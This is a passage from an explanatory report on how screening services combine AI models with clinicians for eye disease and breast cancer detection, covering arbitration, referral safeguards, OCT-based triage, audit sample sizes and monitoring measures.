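When a clinician and a model disagree, a service can send the case to another clinician for arbitration. In Baek and colleagues' simulation, this raised sensitivity for diabetic retinopathy from the model's 93.1% to between 95.9% and 96.8%. Three specialists working without the model reached 97.4%, but the difference could be due to chance. Using the model required about 1.02 human readings per image, compared with about 2.01 without it.

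Arbitration can also reject the model's correct detections. For macular degeneration, the model alone detected 92.9% of cases, but this fell to 84.2% when the two specialists least inclined to report disease checked its results. One of them reported disease in only 7.8% of images, although 14.2% showed it. A service that knows how often each reader reports disease could avoid pairing two such readers.

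In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) measured arbitration with real readers. They used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres and replaced the second human reader with Google's model. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, settled the cases that needed arbitration.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
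|---|---|---|
| Human reader and model, before arbitration | 65.4% | 88.2% |
| Human reader and model, after arbitration | 49.2% | 96.8% |
| Two human readers, after arbitration | 48.0% | 96.5% |

The figures before arbitration assume that a flag from either reader is enough for a recall. All the sensitivities are low because the researchers also counted cancers found up to 39 months later.

The arbitrators overruled the model in 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. In 80 of them, doctors found the cancer only after that screening round. The model's extra sensitivity to early cancers therefore almost disappeared. However, the arbitrators sometimes had good reason to reject the model's marks, because it had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 women whose tumour location was known.

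Replacing the second reader cut estimated reading time by 40%, but arbitrations rose by 142% at one centre and 22% at the other. A service with too few senior readers could therefore save ordinary reading time and still develop a backlog of arbitrations.

Some breast screening services use an AI model to add a check instead of replacing a reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a design in which two radiologists read each case without seeing the model's result. Cases with the model's highest risk score then go to a group discussion, even if neither radiologist saw anything suspicious. In the GEMINI study, an AI-assisted review after routine reading helped find 11 more cancers, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. Four of those cases had already been through arbitration.

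*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 463,094 women in Germany. With AI support, pairs of radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and did not recall more women. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of women may have differed.

#### Second opinions on cancelled referrals

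In services where clinicians review only flagged cases, arbitration could focus on the flags they want to dismiss. In the invented eye service, the clinician dismisses 1,329 flags, of which 46 were correct. If a second clinician re-read all 1,329 and recognised half of the 46, the service would catch 23 patients the first clinician had missed, or one for every 58 reads. Reviewing cleared cases would catch about one for every 290. The second clinician would also reinstate some false alarms.

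A stricter option is Doshi and Shah's "safety floor", which would stop clinicians from cancelling the model's referrals. In their test of two models, it preserved 12 correct referrals but also kept 34 extra false alarms. However, 41% of the test images showed referable disease. At the invented service's prevalence of 5%, the same error rates would produce about 37 extra false alarms for every correct referral preserved. The rule therefore suits services where disease is common or specialist examinations are easy to arrange. Other services could let clinicians cancel a referral only after a new test.

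### Using new information

A second reader of the same photograph tends to share some of the model's errors. A different test is less likely to share them because it can show something the photograph does not.

In diabetic macular oedema, for example, leaking fluid makes the macula swell. A retinal photograph shows only indirect signs of this, such as deposits left by the fluid. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses light to produce a cross-section of the retina, which shows the fluid itself. According to *Current Trends in AI and Eye Disease Diagnostics*, models that read photographs have an average sensitivity of 92.6% and specificity of 91.1% for macular oedema, compared with 95.9% and 97.9% for models that read OCT scans.

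#### The Hong Kong trial

In *An AI-Based OCT System to Detect Diabetic Macular Edema*, Zhang, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested whether an OCT scan could reduce unnecessary referrals. They first ran a model on 1,200 OCT scans from 603 patients without letting it affect the patients' care. It rejected 86 scans as ungradable and marked 49 of the others as uncertain. Its sensitivity was 98.8% and its specificity 90.7%.

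The researchers then recruited 276 people whose screening photographs suggested macular oedema. Under the usual rules, all of them would be referred to a specialist. The researchers randomly assigned 139 people to follow those rules. For the other 137, the referral decision also took into account the model's reading of an OCT scan. For ethical reasons, everyone eventually saw a specialist, so the researchers could check whether the people the new pathway would not have referred had the disease.

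| | Photograph only | Photograph and OCT model |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals that were unnecessary | 69.1% | 24.1% |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 100% |
| Specificity | 0% | 86.5% |

The usual pathway's specificity was 0% by design, because it referred everyone in the trial. With the OCT model, about 82 of the 95 people without oedema would have avoided a referral.

The trial's formal aim was to show non-inferiority, meaning that the share of unnecessary referrals would be no more than 20 percentage points higher with the new pathway. This was easy to show because the usual pathway already referred every healthy person in the trial. The 45-point reduction is much more informative.

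The evidence on missed disease is weaker. The paper gives a confidence interval of 100% to 100% for sensitivity, but only about 42 people in the OCT group had oedema. A pathway that missed 7% of cases would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of missing none in a group that size. People whose oedema the photographs had missed never entered the trial, so the scan couldn't help them.

The trial had no comparison group in which clinicians read the scans, so its results can't separate the benefit of the scan from that of the model. Several researchers have ties to industry, and two hold related patents (HealthDay, 2026).

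Extra information can also mislead readers. In Warren and colleagues' study, earlier mammograms were available for 75% of the cancers that arbitrators wrongly dismissed, compared with 51% of all arbitrated cases in the AI group. Readers said the earlier images had affected their decision in about two-thirds of the dismissed cancers that had them. One possible reason is that a slow-growing cancer looks harmless if it has changed little since the last screen.

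### Auditing cleared cases

A service can estimate how much disease its model misses by having clinicians review a random sample of cleared cases. If the true miss rate among cleared cases is *m*, the chance of finding no misses in *n* reviews is:

chance of no misses = (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *n* reviews of cleared patients find no missed disease, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/*n*, because at that rate the chance of finding no misses is only 5%. For example, *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* reports no referable disease among 780 cleared patients. The true miss rate could still be as high as 3/780, or one in 260. To rule out a rate of one in 2,000, a service would need about 6,000 reviews without a miss. A single miss would raise the upper bound to about 4.7/*n*.

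Checking a fixed percentage of images, such as the 10% of normal images checked in England, provides much more evidence in a large service than in a small one. The figures in the table are for a model that clears 81% of patients, as in the invented eye service.

| | Small service | Large service |
|---|---|---|
| Patients screened a year | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| Cleared cases in a 10% sample | 162 | 16,230 |
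| Upper bound after a year with no misses | 1 in 54 | 1 in 5,410 |
| Time needed for 6,000 reviews | 37 years | Less than 5 months |

If its true miss rate were about one in 200, as in the invented service, the small service would have a 45% chance of finding no misses in a year. Small services could get a useful answer sooner by combining their results, if they use the same software version and similar cameras. A large service could review a smaller percentage, or use the extra reviews to compare groups of patients.

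These calculations assume the reviewer recognises every missed case. If the reviewer finds only 70%, ruling out a miss rate of one in 2,000 takes about 8,600 reviews with no misses found, instead of 6,000. At 50%, it takes 12,000. A better reference standard, such as a full eye examination for some cleared patients, could reveal disease that neither the model nor the reviewer can see in the photograph.

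A low miss rate among cleared cases can be misleading when disease is rare. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* reports that a retinal model in Liberia missed referable disease in only one of the 1,184 people it cleared. But only 11 people had referable disease, and the model found 10 of them. With so few cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as 59%. A service should therefore base its target for this miss rate on how common the disease is.

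Reviewers will usually find more misses if they concentrate on poor photographs or scores just below the threshold. Amoei and colleagues favour this targeted review over checking a fixed share of cases. But its results can't be used directly to estimate the overall miss rate, so a service that wants that figure also needs to review a random sample.

It takes even more cases to show that a clinician's errors are independent of a model's. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a site might reject a model if it and the clinician are wrong together more than 1.2 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. In their invented example, a pair with independent errors would pass this test in only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000. Most clinics could not run an audit of 20,000 cases on their own.

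### What should a service record?

A service needs several measures because each one can reveal a different problem.

| Measure | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Share of cases flagged each week | A threshold that no longer suits the patients or cameras |
| Flags that clinicians overturn | False alarms removed and, if someone re-reads a sample, correct referrals lost |
| All-clears that clinicians overturn | Misses caught, or excessive caution if few of these patients have disease |
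| Each reader's overturn rates | Readers who reject or accept far more results than their colleagues |
| Disease found later in cleared patients | Errors that the model and clinician both made |
| Results by patient group, camera and clinic | Problems that the overall average hides |
| Results before and after a software update | New errors or a change in workload |

Overturn rates alone don't show whether the reader or the model was right. A reader who almost never overturns the model's all-clear may be using an excellent model or may have stopped looking carefully. To find out which, a service could add images with known disease to the reader's ordinary work and measure how many the reader identifies.

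Finding shared errors usually requires linking screening records to later hospital diagnoses. In Warren and colleagues' study, 371 of the 723 cancers were found only between screens or at the next round, so a service that counted only cancers found at the original screen would have left out more than half. But this information arrived up to 39 months later, too late for a service to use it to spot a new fault.

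Results for patient groups are often too uncertain to be reassuring. Although the same study was large, 25 of its 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 cancers. A service may need to combine several years of data or work with other services before it can tell whether a model misses more disease in one group.

How often an AI model flags patients can depend on the imaging machine as well as the patients. Kelly and colleagues found that Google's model flagged 10.9% of women whose mammograms came from a newer X-ray machine and 6.3% of those from an older machine by the same manufacturer. Flag rates also varied so much from week to week that a gradual change would be hard to spot.

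A service can test a software update by running the old and new versions on the same stored images, so that any difference in results comes from the software and not from a change in patients. The images should include milder disease as well as cancers or severe retinopathy, because the DERM update that reduced false alarms also labelled more precancerous and atypical lesions as benign. Amoei and colleagues recommend a new audit after every major update and want each site to name people with the authority to pause the model.
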